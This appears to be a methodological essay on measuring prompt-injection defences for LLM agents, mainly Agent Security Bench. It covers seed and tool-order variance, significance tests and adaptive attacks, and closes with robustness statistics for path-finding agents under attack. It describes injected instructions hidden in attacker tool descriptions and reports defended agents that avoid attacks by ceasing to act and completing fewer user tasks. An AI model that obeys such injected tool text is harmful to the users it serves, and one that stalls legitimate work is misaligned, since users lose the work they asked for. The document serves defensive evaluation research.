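Bounite and Iklassov used 400 attacked cases from Agent Security Bench (ASB). The cases cover ten scenarios, such as a financial analyst or a medical adviser, with 40 attacker tools for each. In every case, the agent can use the scenario's two harmless tools and one attacker tool, whose description contains an injected instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker tool and the attacker's goal then appears in the transcript.

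ASB's code collects the names of the three tools in a Python set, which has no fixed order. Python arranges the names by their hashes, which are numbers it computes from each name and a "hash seed" that changes each time Python starts. ASB then turns the set into a list and shows it to the agent, so the hash seed determines which tool comes first.

In one case, the agent acted as a psychological counsellor and the attacker tool was called DiagnosisManipulation. Llama-3.1-8B resisted the attack when this tool came last in the list, but not when it came first. The user's task, the tools and the injected text were the same both times.

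Bounite and Iklassov tested seven open-weight agents with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They removed other sources of randomness by having each model always choose its most likely next word and handle one request at a time. Repeating a run with the same seed on the same server then gave the same outcome in every case. Changing the seed did not:

| Agent | Seeds | Outcomes changed between two seeds (range) | Outcomes changed across all seeds | Range of ASR (points) |
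|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 14.2% (12.0 to 17.0) | 27.2% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 9.5% (8.0 to 10.5) | 16.8% | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4 | 6.0% (4.5 to 7.0) | 11.0% | 2.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 4 | 5.1% (3.8 to 6.3) | 8.9% | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 4.0% (3.5 to 4.2) | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 2.5% (1.5 to 3.2) | 5.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 2.3% (1.8 to 2.8) | 4.2% | 1.5 |

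Most of these changes cancel out in the ASR. Gemma-3-27B had 33 successful attacks with each of two seeds, an ASR of 8.2%, but 28 of its outcomes (7.0%) differed between the seeds. Fourteen attacks succeeded only with one seed and 14 only with the other, so more than 40% of the attacks that succeeded with either seed failed with the other.

The tool order explains all of the changes. Comparing each case across every pair of seeds for every agent gives 20,770 comparisons. In 5,439 of them, both seeds produced the same tool order, and the outcome never changed. All 1,313 changed outcomes were among the 15,331 comparisons in which the tool order differed.

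### Sorting the tools

Sorting the tools alphabetically would make the results independent of the seed, but it would also bias them. All of ASB's attacker tools have capitalized names like DiagnosisManipulation, while its harmless tools have lower-case names with underscores. Computers normally sort capital letters before lower-case ones, so a sorted list puts the attacker tool first and a reverse-sorted list puts it last.

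| Agent | ASR, reverse-sorted | ASR, sorted | Attack succeeds only when sorted / only when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.2% | 84 / 9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.8% | 25.2% | 28 / 2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 29.1% | 35.7% | 33 / 7 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, sorting the list instead of reverse-sorting it raised the ASR by 18.8 points. The exact McNemar p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ after a Holm correction for seven agents. For the four agents not in the table, the ASR changed by at most 2.5 points.

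These McNemar tests treat the 40 cases in a scenario as independent, so Bounite and Iklassov also ran a sign-flip test on the ten scenarios. The result remains significant for both Llama agents (adjusted p = 0.027 and 0.047) but not for Mistral-Nemo-12B, whose adjusted p-value rises from 0.0002 to 0.41.

The tool order can also change the gap between agents. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B are 0.4 points apart with the reverse-sorted list and 12.6 points apart with the sorted one. If an attacker can choose where its tool appears, the relevant ASR for Llama-3.1-8B is 48.2%. If the position is random, the average over many random orders is more relevant, and Bounite and Iklassov put it at 38.1%.

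### Comparing an agent with itself

Two runs of the same undefended agent with different seeds form a null pair, in which any significant difference is a false positive. The seven agents provide 52 null pairs, and the exact McNemar test rejected the null hypothesis for three of them, or 5.8%, which is close to the nominal 5%. Bounite and Iklassov say this rate neither shows nor rules out a fault in the test, because pairs from the same agent share runs. For example, four seeds give six pairs, and one unusual run affects three of them.

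The spread of the ASR is more informative. Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds in a particular case when the seed is random. The outcome has variance p(1 − p), and two runs disagree on the case with probability 2p(1 − p), which is exactly twice as much. If n cases vary independently and two runs disagree on an average share I of them, the ASR of one run therefore has variance

I / 2n

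For Llama-3.1-8B, I is 0.142 and n is 400, so the standard deviation should be √(0.142/800), or 1.33 points. The observed standard deviation across its five seeds was 2.09 points. Averaged over the seven agents, the observed variance was 1.7 times the predicted variance. Only 1.6% of 20,000 simulations with independent cases produced a ratio that large.

The cases are not independent because one seed determines every tool order in a run. All 40 cases in a scenario share the same two harmless tools, so a seed that places them late in the list puts the attacker tool first in most of the 40 cases.

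The McNemar test makes the same independence assumption. Its standard error for the difference between two runs is √(b + c)/n, where b and c count the discordant pairs in each direction. This matches the standard deviation predicted by the formula above. If the true variance is 1.7 times the predicted variance, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 13% of the time.

The problem may be worse for some agents. When Bounite and Iklassov repeatedly drew pairs of undefended runs, the McNemar test was significant in 22.3% of draws for Llama-3.1-8B and 17.3% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Those rates roughly match two rejections among Llama's ten null pairs and one among Mistral's six, which would account for all three rejections. The reassuring overall rate of 5.8% may therefore average over two agents for which the test is unreliable and five for which it rarely rejects. Four or five seeds per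 agent are too few to be sure.

The two Llama-3.1-8B runs that were furthest apart differed by 5.0 points, or 20 cases. Any two of the model's runs had between 48 and 68 discordant pairs, so the exact McNemar p-value for these two must be between about 0.006 and 0.02. If one of these two runs had used a defence that did nothing, a researcher could have reported that the defence had a significant effect.

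### Why one run of each agent is not enough

A McNemar test on one defended and one undefended run checks whether attacks succeeded more often in one run than in the other, beyond what chance differences between cases would explain. A claim about the agents also requires the result to hold for other runs. A single pair of runs can't show this because it includes only one seed per agent. Adding cases doesn't help if the same seed affects all of them.

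ASB's sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by 4.5 points when the runs with and without the defence both used seed 0, but by only 1.8 points when both used seed 1.

A laboratory that fixed the seed at 0 could reproduce the 4.5 points exactly, but the repeats would add no evidence about other seeds. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes identical requests to a deterministic model as "runtime replays, not new model draws".

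Many published effects are small enough for seed variation to matter. The original ASB paper reports 39 effects of its three prompt-based defences on 13 models, each as a single number without a variance. Their median size is 2.75 points, and 32 of them are no larger than the 5-point difference that changing only the seed made for Llama-3.1-8B. Bounite and Iklassov tested different models from those 13, so this comparison doesn't show that the 32 effects are due to chance.

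### A worst-case margin

Bounite and Iklassov propose three tests that account for tool order. The most cautious, the margin test, checks whether a different order could have reversed the sign of the defence's effect.

Each changed outcome moves an agent's ASR by 1/n. Between seeds 0 and 1, the outcome changed in 59 of Llama-3.1-8B's 400 cases without a defence and in 44 with the sandwich defence. If all of these changes had worked against the defence, its effect would have moved by

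(59 + 44) / 400 = 25.8 points

An effect passes only if it is larger than this margin with both seeds. The sandwich defence's effects of 4.5 and 1.8 points are far too small.

The margin test makes no assumption about how a developer chose the seed, so it gives some protection against one who tries many seeds and reports the most flattering one. It does assume that no other order would change more outcomes than the measured change of seed did. This assumption can fail, since the share of changed outcomes for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 12% to 17% depending on the pair of seeds. The test also requires the defended and undefended runs to be alike in every other respect.

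They applied the test to three defences on six agents. Besides the sandwich defence, these were instructional prevention, which wraps a warning around the task, and delimiters, which mark where the task begins and ends. Five of the 18 combinations passed, and the table also includes two that failed:

| Defence and agent | Change in ASR with two seeds (points) | Margin | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
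| Instructional prevention, Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2, −25.1 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Instructional prevention, Llama-3.1-8B | −23.0, −21.2 | 20.2 | Yes |
| Instructional prevention, Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0, −8.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Delimiters, Qwen3.5-9B | −8.2, −8.5 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Delimiters, Qwen3-8B | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Sandwich, Qwen3-32B | −18.5, −16.0 | 21.0 | No |
| Sandwich, Llama-3.1-8B | −4.5, −1.8 | 25.8 | No |

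The delimiters passed the test even though they made Qwen3-8B much more vulnerable, so a pass doesn't mean that a defence works. A real effect can also fail the test. Without a defence, Qwen3-32B's ASR stayed within 1.8 points over four seeds, so the seed is very unlikely to explain a fall of 16 points or more. That fall fails the test because the margin counts every changed outcome against the defence, while different seeds usually change outcomes in both directions.

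The worst case is plausible when someone chooses the order. Of the 93 outcomes that changed for Llama-3.1-8B between the sorted and reverse-sorted lists, 84 changed in the same direction. For randomly drawn seeds, however, the margin test is much stricter than necessary.

### Drawing the tool orders at random

The other two tests can detect smaller effects because they use many runs with random tool orders. Bounite and Iklassov changed ASB so that a random number called a key shuffles the three tools separately in each case. With the key fixed, changing Python's hash seed did not change any outcome for any of the seven agents.

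Changing the key still changed the outcome in 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's cases, about as many as changing the hash seed did. But each case now has its own shuffle, so the cases vary independently. The variance of the ASR was 0.9 times the predicted value, and only 3 of 198 null pairs differed significantly.

The randomisation test compares, for example, six defended runs with six undefended ones, each with its own seed. If the defence has no effect, the labels "defended" and "undefended" are arbitrary. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 runs to label as defended. The test calculates the difference in mean ASR for each choice, and the p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large in absolute value as the observed one.

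The smallest possible p-value is 2/924, or 0.0022. Bounite and Iklassov began with four runs per agent, which allow only 70 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value was 2/70, or 0.029. After a Holm correction for six comparisons, no result could have been significant, so they added more runs.

This test treats each run as a single observation, so the cases don't need to be independent. It requires the researchers to draw the keys at random and carry out all the runs in the same way. Its null hypothesis is that the defence changes nothing.

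A remaining weakness is that one agent may get less favourable keys by chance. With separate keys for the two groups of runs, the sandwich defence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by 3.2 points. But the undefended agent's ASR was 1.6 points higher with the defended group's keys than with its own. When both groups used the defended group's keys, the defence lowered ASR by 4.8 points.

The matched test avoids this problem by running both agents with the same keys, so they see the same tool order in every case. A sign-flip test on the difference in ASR for each key gives the p-value. The sign-flip test assumes that the differences are independent and, if the defence has no effect, symmetric around zero. With eight keys, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008.

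Matching the keys changed one conclusion. With separate keys, the sandwich defence seemed to raise Qwen3.5-9B's ASR by 1.2 points (adjusted p = 0.013). With eight matched keys, the increase was 0.4 points and no longer significant (adjusted p = 0.25), so most of the apparent increase had come from the difference in keys.

### Planted effects

To measure the power of these tests, one needs comparisons in which the true effect is known. Bounite and Iklassov created them from 12 undefended runs of Llama-3.1-8B. They randomly divided the runs into two groups of six, then chose some cases at random and made the attack fail in those cases in every run of one group. Repeating this 2,000 times showed how often each test detected the planted effect:

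| Planted fall in ASR | Randomisation test, six runs per group | McNemar test, one run per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 point | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% |
| 5 points | 100% | 69.2% |

The randomisation test's advantage comes mainly from using six times as many runs. Two keyed runs of Llama-3.1-8B differ on about 54 of the 400 cases, so the standard error of a single comparison is √54/400, or 1.8 points. A 3-point effect is then 1.6 standard errors from zero. Averaging six runs per group reduces the standard error to 0.75 points, which puts the same effect 4 standard errors from zero.

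On the other two agents, the McNemar test detected a 3-point effect 53.5% and 74.9% of the time, because the tool order affected those agents less. The randomisation test again detected it every time. The margin test didn't detect any planted effect on Llama-3.1-8B, even at 10 points. These rates are rough guides to power, since the 2,000 repetitions reuse the same 12 runs.

The extra runs are practical for models of this size. One run of the 400 cases takes 0.5 to 2.4 hours on a GPU, so comparing two agents with eight seeds each takes roughly 8 to 38 hours.

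### A small effect, confirmed

Bounite and Iklassov then retested the sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Before starting, they fixed the number of runs, the test and the Holm correction for two comparisons. They used the same eight new keys with and without the defence.

Llama-3.1-8B's ASR was 3.5 to 6.0 points lower with the defence for every key, and 4.8 points lower on average. The p-value was 0.008, the minimum possible, or 0.016 after the correction. Qwen3.5-9B's ASR changed by an average of +0.3 points, with an adjusted p-value of 0.125.

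A paired t-test on the eight differences gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.1 to 5.5 points. The two single-seed results, 4.5 and 1.8 points, came from the same defence on the same agent, but only the first falls within this interval. The interval reflects variation from the random tool order on the same 400 cases, but not variation from new cases or scenarios.

### Agents that stopped acting

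A statistically significant effect isn't necessarily an improvement in security. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that differences in ASR often don't support researchers' conclusions about which system is safer. In ASB, an attack also counts as a failure if the agent does nothing, which explains much of the benefit of the strongest defences.

With instructional prevention, Mistral-Nemo-12B often answered with a written plan and never called a tool. The share of cases in which it called at least one tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%. The defence stopped 110 attacks that had succeeded on the undefended agent, and in 76 of them (69%) the defended agent made no tool call. The same happened, to different degrees, in all four combinations in which a defence lowered the ASR by more than the margin:

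| Defence and agent | Stopped attacks with no tool call | User tasks completed, without and with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional prevention, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 69% | 2.3%, 2.3% |
| Delimiters, Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 33.5%, 14.8% |
| Instructional prevention, Qwen3.5-9B | 54% | 33.5%, 18.0% |
| Instructional prevention, Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 50.5%, 17.0% |

The completion rates appear to come from the attacked runs, so they measure utility under attack rather than clean utility. Two of the agents did much less of the user's work with these defences. Mistral-Nemo-12B completed almost none of its tasks in either condition.

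The sandwich defence reduces Llama-3.1-8B's ASR much less than instructional prevention does, but its overall effect is better. The agent made at least one tool call in every attack that the defence stopped, and it completed slightly more of the user's tasks with the defence (54.8%) than without it (50.5%).

Calculating the ASR only over cases in which the agent called a tool can separate caution from inaction. By this measure, instructional prevention still helped Mistral-Nemo-12B, whose ASR fell from 32.8% to 11.9%. Delimiters didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, whose ASR was 24.5% without them and 26.0% with them.

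These figures can mislead because the defence changes which cases count. If a defended agent stops calling tools mainly in the cases where attacks used to succeed, its ASR over the remaining cases will fall even though it is no better at resisting attacks. Including only cases in which both agents called a tool would at least keep the comparison paired.

*Harness Matters* (2026), which tests agents that use websites, handles inaction differently by pairing every attack with a harmless task that needs the same kind of interaction. A failed attack counts as a successful defence only if the agent can do the harmless task. Otherwise, the failure counts as a lack of capability.

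*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) labels a trial inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no security warning. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring utility on attacked cases to check whether a defence blocks the attack "by paralysing the agent".

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also calculates ASR over only the cases in which the agent completed the user's task. This can leave very few cases. One agent scored 100% on this measure in one domain, where it had completed only three tasks.

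### Requests that never reached the model

ASB also counts an attack as a failure if a software error stops the request from reaching the model. Its standard program begins each conversation with two system messages, and the software for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B rejects this format. Bounite and Iklassov mistakenly launched four runs this way. All 400 requests in each run failed, and ASB reported an ASR of 0%.

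A significance test makes this error look like strong evidence. Attacks on the undefended Qwen3.5-9B succeed in about 79 of 400 cases. If this run were compared with one in which every request failed, all 79 would be discordant pairs in the same direction, and the exact McNemar p-value would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

Partial failures are harder to notice than complete ones. With delimiters, the software for Mistral-Nemo-12B rejected up to 71 of the 400 cases, compared with four without them. ASB reported an ASR of 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it, so the delimiters seemed to make no difference. But on the 320 cases that reached the model in all four runs, the ASR rose from 30.3% without delimiters to 35.6% with them.

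Bounite and Iklassov recommend a third outcome, "inconclusive", for cases like these. Excluding them is also imperfect, because the rejected cases may differ from the rest. In the run with 71 rejections, 120 attacks succeeded, so the ASR over all 400 cases could be anywhere from 30.0% (if all the rejected cases had failed) to 47.8% (if all had succeeded).

### Repeated runs on other benchmarks

The evidence on hash seeds comes from a single preprint and mostly one benchmark. The agents with a measurable seed effect are open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and each ran with only three to six seeds. On InjecAgent, which always lists its tools in the same order, changing the seed affected none of 397 outcomes. On AgentDojo, the seed changes what the agent sees in only 35 of 726 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B's outcome changed in six of those.

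Other sources of variation are harder to avoid. Bounite and Iklassov also tested two commercial models through Google's servers. Between identical runs on ASB, 13.8% of outcomes changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, too many to tell whether the hash seed had any effect. Even with open models and the same seed, two servers with identical settings differed on up to 116 of 397 InjecAgent outcomes. Researchers therefore need repeated runs even when a benchmark has a fixed tool order.

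Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, found a similar pattern on AgentDojo with a different method. They replayed each episode up to the point where the agent first read the injected instruction, then let the agent continue from there several times. They tested several models with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting.

For most of the models, two continuations had the same outcome in 90% to 99% of cases without thinking, but in only 65% to 94% with thinking. The overall ASR was again much steadier, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.5 to 3.4 points. For Qwen3-8B with thinking, Jia and colleagues needed between 3 and 11 runs on three of the four suites to have a 90% probability of identifying a case's more likely outcome.

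Single runs were unreliable for small effects. In the travel suite, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's ASR by 4.6 points on average, but 14% of single-run comparisons showed an increase. That rate implies a standard error of about 4.3 points, almost as large as the effect. These figures leave out variation before the agent reads the injection, so full runs may differ more.

Benchmarks without attacks give mixed evidence on how much scores vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had varying results on the other 16, but its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) cites another benchmark in which about half of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same task.

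Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found much less variation in a simpler setting, where a model only has to produce the correct tool call. They ran three models ten times on 150 cases, with sampling randomness switched off. At most 2.7% of the cases ever changed outcome.

They also made harmless changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces or adding a label around the request. They report that these changes produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeated runs, but this compares two different quantities. The standard deviation for repeated runs describes the average over 150 cases, while the one for prompt changes describes single cases. Averaging over 150 independent cases by itself reduces a standard deviation by a factor of about 12.

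The share of changed outcomes allows a fairer comparison, and their published figures are enough to estimate it:

| Model | Outcomes changed between two identical runs | Outcomes changed between two wordings (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.1% | about 2.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | about 1.0% | about 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 1.2% | about 3.4% |

Rewording clearly causes more variation than repetition for two of the models, but not for Llama-3.3-70B. As on ASB, a researcher who only repeated identical runs could miss an important source of variation.

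Repeated runs still seem uncommon in agent security. According to Bounite and Iklassov, a 2026 survey by Pathade, Pawar and Patil, *Attack success rate is not a number*, found that most papers report neither variance nor repeated runs, and that single runs can rank defences in the wrong order.

Studies often skip repeat runs because of cost. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, used 1,920 runs to cover 48 configurations with 40 cases each and did not repeat any with a different seed. This can be sensible on a limited budget, because new cases reduce variance more than repeats do. But the 40 cases come from just 20 software repositories, which reduces the benefit. Adding cases also can't average out the effect of a setting shared by every case in a run, such as ASB's hash seed. Measuring that effect requires repeating the whole run with other values of the setting.

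## Average and worst-case results for path-finding agents under 21 attack settings

A defence can do well on average over many attacks and still fail against one of them. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) reports both the average and the worst result for teams of agents tested in 21 attack settings. The undefended team's success rate was 95.8% without an attack and averaged 73.3% over the 21 settings, but fell to 2.5% in the worst one. A significance test on the average does little to help assess the worst setting, which is the one an attacker would choose.

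### Three teams, 21 settings and 30 episodes

In each episode, four agents have 64 steps to reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid with random obstacles. Each agent sees only the five-by-five area around it and a hint about the direction of its goal. An attack slightly changes the numbers that encode this view. An agent may then react to a wall that isn't there and get in another agent's way. All four agents run on the same neural network, so they share its weaknesses.

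Ahmed trained the undefended network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first defence, Adv-PPO, continues the training with attacked views mixed in and penalises the network for reacting differently to nearly identical views. The second, Adv-PPO+MACER, trains the Adv-PPO network a little further so that its top action also stays the same under random noise. Ahmed repeated this stage with three random seeds.

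Ten of the attack settings use the two image attacks from the robot study, one-step FGSM and ten-step PGD, at five strengths each. The other 11 imitate faulty sensors by adding Gaussian noise (four strengths), corrupting scattered values (four rates) or blanking out whole layers of the view (three rates).

Each setting has 30 episodes, with the same maps for every network. An episode's score is the share of its four agents that reach their goals, so each success rate covers 120 agents.

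| Network | Clean | Average of 21 settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0% ± 0.8 | 94.8% ± 0.3 | 77.5% ± 6.0 |

(The ± figures are standard deviations over the three seeds.)

Both defences clearly help in the worst case. Even if the four agents in an episode always succeeded or failed together, the 56.7-point gap between the undefended network and Adv-PPO would be about six standard errors. The clean rates correspond to 115, 116 and an average of 114 agents out of 120, and these counts are too close to show whether either defence lowers the clean rate.

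### A bootstrap over attack settings

Ahmed formally compared the two defences. Adv-PPO+MACER's average success rate was 2.4 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 4.9 points. Ahmed calculated the interval using a paired bootstrap that resampled whole settings.

This method treats the 21 settings as a random sample from a population of attacks. But Ahmed chose them by hand, and it is unclear what population they could represent. Many also differ only in strength, and a defence that does better at one strength will usually do better at the next. If each kind of attack counted as one unit, there would be only five, and a sign-flip test could not give a p-value below 0.0625.

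In the published figures, one setting accounts for more than a third of the total gain of about 50 points over all 21 settings, although Ahmed says that the gain is "not driven by a single cell", meaning a single setting. This is the setting where Adv-PPO had its worst result. The other defence must have averaged at least 77.5% there, because that is the average of its own worst results, so it gained at least 18.3 points over Adv-PPO. Without that setting, the mean gain would be at most 1.6 points.

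The bootstrap also leaves out variation between maps. Ahmed's formula for the random seeds includes the episode number but not the type or strength of the attack, so all 21 settings apparently use the same 30 maps. If those maps suited one defence, that defence would have an advantage in every setting, and resampling the settings wouldn't reveal this. Resampling the maps with the settings fixed would answer a clearer question, which is whether the second defence would do better in these 21 settings on new maps.

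Variation between training runs is a further problem. The worst results of Adv-PPO+MACER with the three seeds were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, all well above Adv-PPO's 59.2%. But all three runs started from the same Adv-PPO network, trained with a single seed, and another Adv-PPO run might have had a different worst result. If the worst results of Adv-PPO runs also had a standard deviation of 6 points, the mean difference of 18.3 points would give t = 2.6 on two degrees of freedom and p of about 0.12. The evidence is therefore stronger that the extra training improved this network than that it would improve others.

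### Weak attacks and near-duplicates

Researchers can change a pooled p-value by adding attacks to the list, even if the new attacks provide no new information. The earlier example of 100 attacked cases had 20 discordant pairs in the defence's favour and 8 against. Suppose the researchers add three more settings with the same 100 cases and run a McNemar test on all 400 results:

| Settings added | Discordant pairs | Fall in ASR | z | p-value |
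|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 8 | 12 points | 2.27 | 0.02 |
| Three near-duplicates with identical outcomes | 80 / 32 | 12 points | 4.54 | < 0.00001 |
| Three attacks that never succeed | 20 / 8 | 3 points | 2.27 | 0.02 |
| Three weak attacks, each with 5 discordant pairs in each direction | 35 / 23 | 3 points | 1.58 | 0.12 |

The near-duplicates make the p-value thousands of times smaller because the test counts every copy of a discordant pair as new evidence. Averaging each case over the four settings before testing would bring the p-value back to about 0.02. Attacks that never succeed do not change the McNemar test's result, but they make the defence look a quarter as effective. Weak attacks that sometimes succeed by chance also add noise, which here makes the result non-significant.

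Weak attacks also affect tests that treat each setting as one observation. Suppose a defence improves success by 8, 10, 10 and 12 points in four strong settings. A paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.001. If the researchers add 17 weak settings in which the defence makes no difference, the mean gain falls from 10 points to 1.9 and the p-value rises to about 0.045.

Ahmed's mean gain of 2.4 points depends in the same way on the list of attack settings, even though changing the list would not make either network safer. Adding 21 settings in which the two defences did equally well would reduce the gain to 1.2 points. Adding three near-copies of the setting where Adv-PPO did worst would raise it to at least 4.4 points.

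Researchers who want a pooled result can reduce this problem by fixing the weights in advance, for example by giving each kind of attack the same total weight. They could also test each setting separately, but would then have to correct for 21 tests.

### What an attacker would choose

Ahmed's average weights the success rates in all 21 settings equally, which would be right if the settings were equally common. For sensor faults, one could in principle measure how often each fault occurs and use those frequencies as weights.

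A deliberate attacker who knows which setting works best will use only that one, so an attack's weaker settings matter little if the attacker can use its full strength. Results at those settings help show how performance declines as the attack gets stronger, but averaging over them makes the agent look safer than it is.

The 11 sensor faults probably also raise the undefended network's average. If they did no harm, its average over the ten deliberate attacks would be about 49%, compared with 73.3% over all 21 settings.

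Ahmed's worst case is still only the worst of the tested settings. As a check, Ahmed repeated the PGD attack from five random starting points and reported the lowest success rate:

| Network | Attack strength 0.20 | Attack strength 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 82.5% | 75.8% |

The order of the three networks stayed the same, but this check did not cover one-step FGSM, the attack that did the most damage to the undefended network. At a strength of 0.20, FGSM reduced that network's success rate to 2.5%. Researchers who tested only the ten-step attack, which is usually stronger, would have missed the network's worst failure.

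### The lowest of 21 noisy results

The lowest result in a study tends to be lower than the true minimum, because the setting that produces it is likely to be one where the agent did worse than its true success rate by chance. Suppose the true success rate is 80% in all 21 settings. With 120 independent agents per setting, each result has a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The lowest of 21 independent results averages about 73%, which is 1.9 standard deviations below the true rate. With 100 settings it would average about 71%, although the agent would be no less robust.

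The error is larger if the four agents in an episode tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the standard deviation would be 7.3 points and the lowest of 21 results would average about 66%. Using the same maps in every setting reduces the chance differences between results, because easy or hard maps then raise or lower all of them together.

The error is small for a defence that does much worse in one setting than in the rest, and larger for one that does about equally well in many settings. For Adv-PPO, at most three settings can have success rates as low as 59.2%, since a fourth would pull the average below 92.4% even if all the others were at 100%. If three settings had the same true rate, the lowest result would be about 4 to 8 points too low on average. This is too small to explain the gap to the undefended network, but it could explain part of the gap between the two defences.

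Researchers can correct the bias in the worst-case result by using the first 30 episodes to find the worst setting, then running perhaps 200 new episodes in that setting and reporting only the new result. This result is unbiased for the chosen setting, but it may be slightly above the true minimum because researchers may have chosen the wrong setting from the first 30 episodes. They need to repeat the search for each network because the worst setting may differ between networks.

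Simultaneous confidence intervals require no new episodes. For 95% confidence in all 21 intervals together, each needs a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/21, or 99.76%, so it spans ±3.04 standard errors instead of ±1.96. Like the Bonferroni correction, this works even if the results are related. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to software configurations with arbitrary dependencies.

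The true minimum then lies between the lowest of the 21 lower limits and the lowest of the 21 upper limits. For Adv-PPO, that range is about 46% to 73% if the 120 agents are independent, and wider if they are not.

A lower bound alone on the minimum rate needs no correction for the number of settings. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) defines a 95% lower confidence bound as one that is at or below the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. The lowest of the 21 bounds can't be higher than the bound for the setting with the lowest true rate, so it is also a valid lower bound on that rate. For Adv-PPO, again with independent agents, this bound is about 52%. The claim that a defence beats all five baselines needed no correction for the same reason.

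### Between the average and the minimum

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) recommend measures that focus on the strongest attacks. They studied simulated robots whose sensor readings an attacker can alter. The attackers are trained models, and their strength depends on training choices such as the learning rate. In one comparison of five agents against 432 such attackers, an agent that sometimes failed catastrophically ranked above one that never did on both the mean and the median.

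One measure is the minimum result. Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst X% of attacks, for a chosen X. CVaR equals the mean when X is 100 and the minimum when X is small enough.

The share of strongest attacks included in the average can change which agent ranks first. Suppose two agents face 20 attacks. Against the two strongest, the first agent succeeds 10% and 90% of the time, and the second succeeds 40% and 45% of the time. With a share of 5%, which is one attack, the second agent scores higher (40% against 10%). With a share of 10%, which is two attacks, the first scores higher (50% against 42.5%).

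Andam and colleagues found such a reversal for a simulated two-legged walker. Their defence, Advis, did better than an existing one, SA-Reg, when they counted at most the worst 2% of attackers, but SA-Reg did better when they counted a larger share. The minimum reward was 2,155 for Advis and 401 for SA-Reg, but SA-Reg earned more without an attack (6,129 against 4,627). Andam and colleagues argue that the share should depend on the application and be small where even rare failures are unacceptable. Like a non-inferiority margin, the share should be fixed in advance.

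CVaR is less noisy than the minimum because it averages several results, but it needs a long list of attacks. The worst 5% of Ahmed's 21 settings is a single setting. CVaR also depends on which other attacks are in the list. Adding harmless attacks raises it, because the worst 5% then includes milder attacks, but doesn't change the minimum.

A second finding from Andam and colleagues raises doubts about using the same fixed list for every defence. They tested six defences against 432 attackers and picked out the strongest 5% (about 22) against each. These groups overlapped little, so an attacker that works well against one defence is often weak against another. A short list can therefore make a defence look robust because nobody tuned the attacks to it.

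The study's main results use 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. The study also used the full set to choose the training settings for each defence. If the reported results come from the same attackers, the published minimums may be somewhat too high, because picking the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones.

### Attacks outside the tested set

Even a long list of attacks leaves out those that someone might design later with knowledge of the defence. In March 2025, researchers reported that such adaptive attacks got past all eight of the LLM agent defences they tested, each time with an attack success rate above 50%.

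*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study with a similar result. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences it covered, although most of these had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Narisetty and colleagues tested a newer defence, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules outside the model. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on three AgentDojo suites, with eight user tasks from each. These are the averages over three runs:

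| Suite | ASR, undefended | ASR, Progent, standard attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

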